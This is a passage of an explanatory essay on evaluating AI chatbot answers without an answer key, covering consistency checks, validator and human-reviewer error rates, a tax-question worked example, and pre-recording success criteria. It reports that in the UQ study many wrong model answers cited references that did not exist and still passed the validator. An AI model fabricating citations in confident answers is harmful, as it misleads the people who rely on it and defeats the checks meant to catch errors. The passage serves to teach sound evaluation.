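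Many other pairs of questions allow the same test. For example, a bill can't be more likely to pass by March than by December, and the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent on such checks, so a user who tries a few will probably find contradictions.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Probabilities of 10% taxable and 90% exempt would have added up, but so would 90% taxable and 10% exempt, and both can't be good forecasts. In the eye-chart study, every E on a uniform chart pointed the same way, and Gemini in fast mode gave them all the same direction in 96% of trials, as it should have. But it was right only 43% of the time over all the charts. It was the least accurate of the chatbots, and a user who screened them for consistency would have approved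 it.

### People without the answer

Someone usually still has to read the answer and decide whether it is right. People have the same difficulty as the validators, since a well-written wrong answer can look just like a right one. In the UQ study, many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist, and the validator had passed them. A reader who doesn't look up the references is no more likely than the validator to notice.

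In a smaller comparison, Nie and colleagues had people and the validator judge answers to 25 of the unanswered questions. Of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator passed three and the people accepted one. They agreed on every answer from the other three models, but all of those were rejections, so the agreement is weak evidence that the validator can recognize a correct answer. The researchers treat the human verdicts as the truth. They have little choice without an answer key, but this means the comparison can't measure how often the people accepted a wrong answer. Epoch AI avoided human marking for its open problems partly because even experts make mistakes when they check written mathematics.

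We can measure those mistakes by including some answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose our user plans to have a bookkeeper review the system's answers to her open tax questions. She first picks 40 questions she has the key to, 20 that the same system answered correctly and 20 that it answered incorrectly, all in its usual confident style. The bookkeeper doesn't see the key or know how many answers are wrong. He accepts 18 of the right answers and eight of the wrong ones.

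He is a validator with s = 90% and f = 40%, so the earlier formula applies. If half the system's answers to her open questions are right, about 69% of those he accepts will be right. If only 5% are right, about 11% of those he accepts will be. His approval is therefore useful evidence on ordinary questions but very weak evidence on the hardest ones. Twenty wrong answers are too few to estimate f precisely (the standard error is 11 percentage points), but they are enough to show that his approval can't replace an answer key.

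She should look at which wrong answers he accepted. If most of them cited a rule that doesn't exist, she can ask him to look up every reference, then test him again on new answers. She can also ask a tax lawyer to review random samples of the answers he accepted and the ones he rejected. The rejected ones matter because he may be discarding good answers without anyone noticing.

### Recording the answer before the truth is known

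Whatever method she uses, our user should write down what would count as a right answer before she finds out whether the system was right. Otherwise she will be tempted to read a vague answer generously if she likes the system, or harshly if she has begun to distrust it. Before any model had solved one of its open problems, for example, Epoch published the reasons it might later discount a solution, such as a forgotten paper that already contained most of the proof.

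For the grant, her record might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact text she sent, with the facts about the grant |
| System | Model name, settings, date, new session, memory off |
| Answer and confidence | Not taxable, 90% |
| Same question reversed | Exempt, 60% |
| Comparison | A second chatbot's answer and confidence |
| Marked right if | The tax office confirms in writing that the grant is exempt |
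| Marked wrong if | The tax office confirms in writing that it is taxable |
| Not scored if | The ruling depends on facts that she left out of the question |
| Date to check | December 31 next year |

She should save the record where she can't secretly change it, for example by emailing it to a friend. When the ruling arrives, someone who hasn't seen the confidence should mark the answer, because people more easily forgive a wrong answer that came with doubts. She can then record the confidence and outcome and score them like any other pair, but separately from the 100 questions with known answers.

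Even for a perfectly calibrated system, the measured accuracy of 40 answers given at 90% confidence has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. More answers would reduce this error, which is a reason to start early and to record routine questions as well as important ones.

She also has to count the answers that are still open. Suppose she has recorded 50 answers and can now check 30 of them, and 24 of those 30 are right. The accuracy so far is 80%, but the final figure could be anywhere from 48%, if all 20 open answers are wrong, to 88%, if they are all right. Since easy questions tend to resolve first, it is more likely to be below 80% than above it. If an open question matters enough, she can pay for an expert's opinion instead of waiting. She should choose some of those questions at random, because if she pays to check only the answers that look suspicious, the results will make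 the system seem worse than it is.
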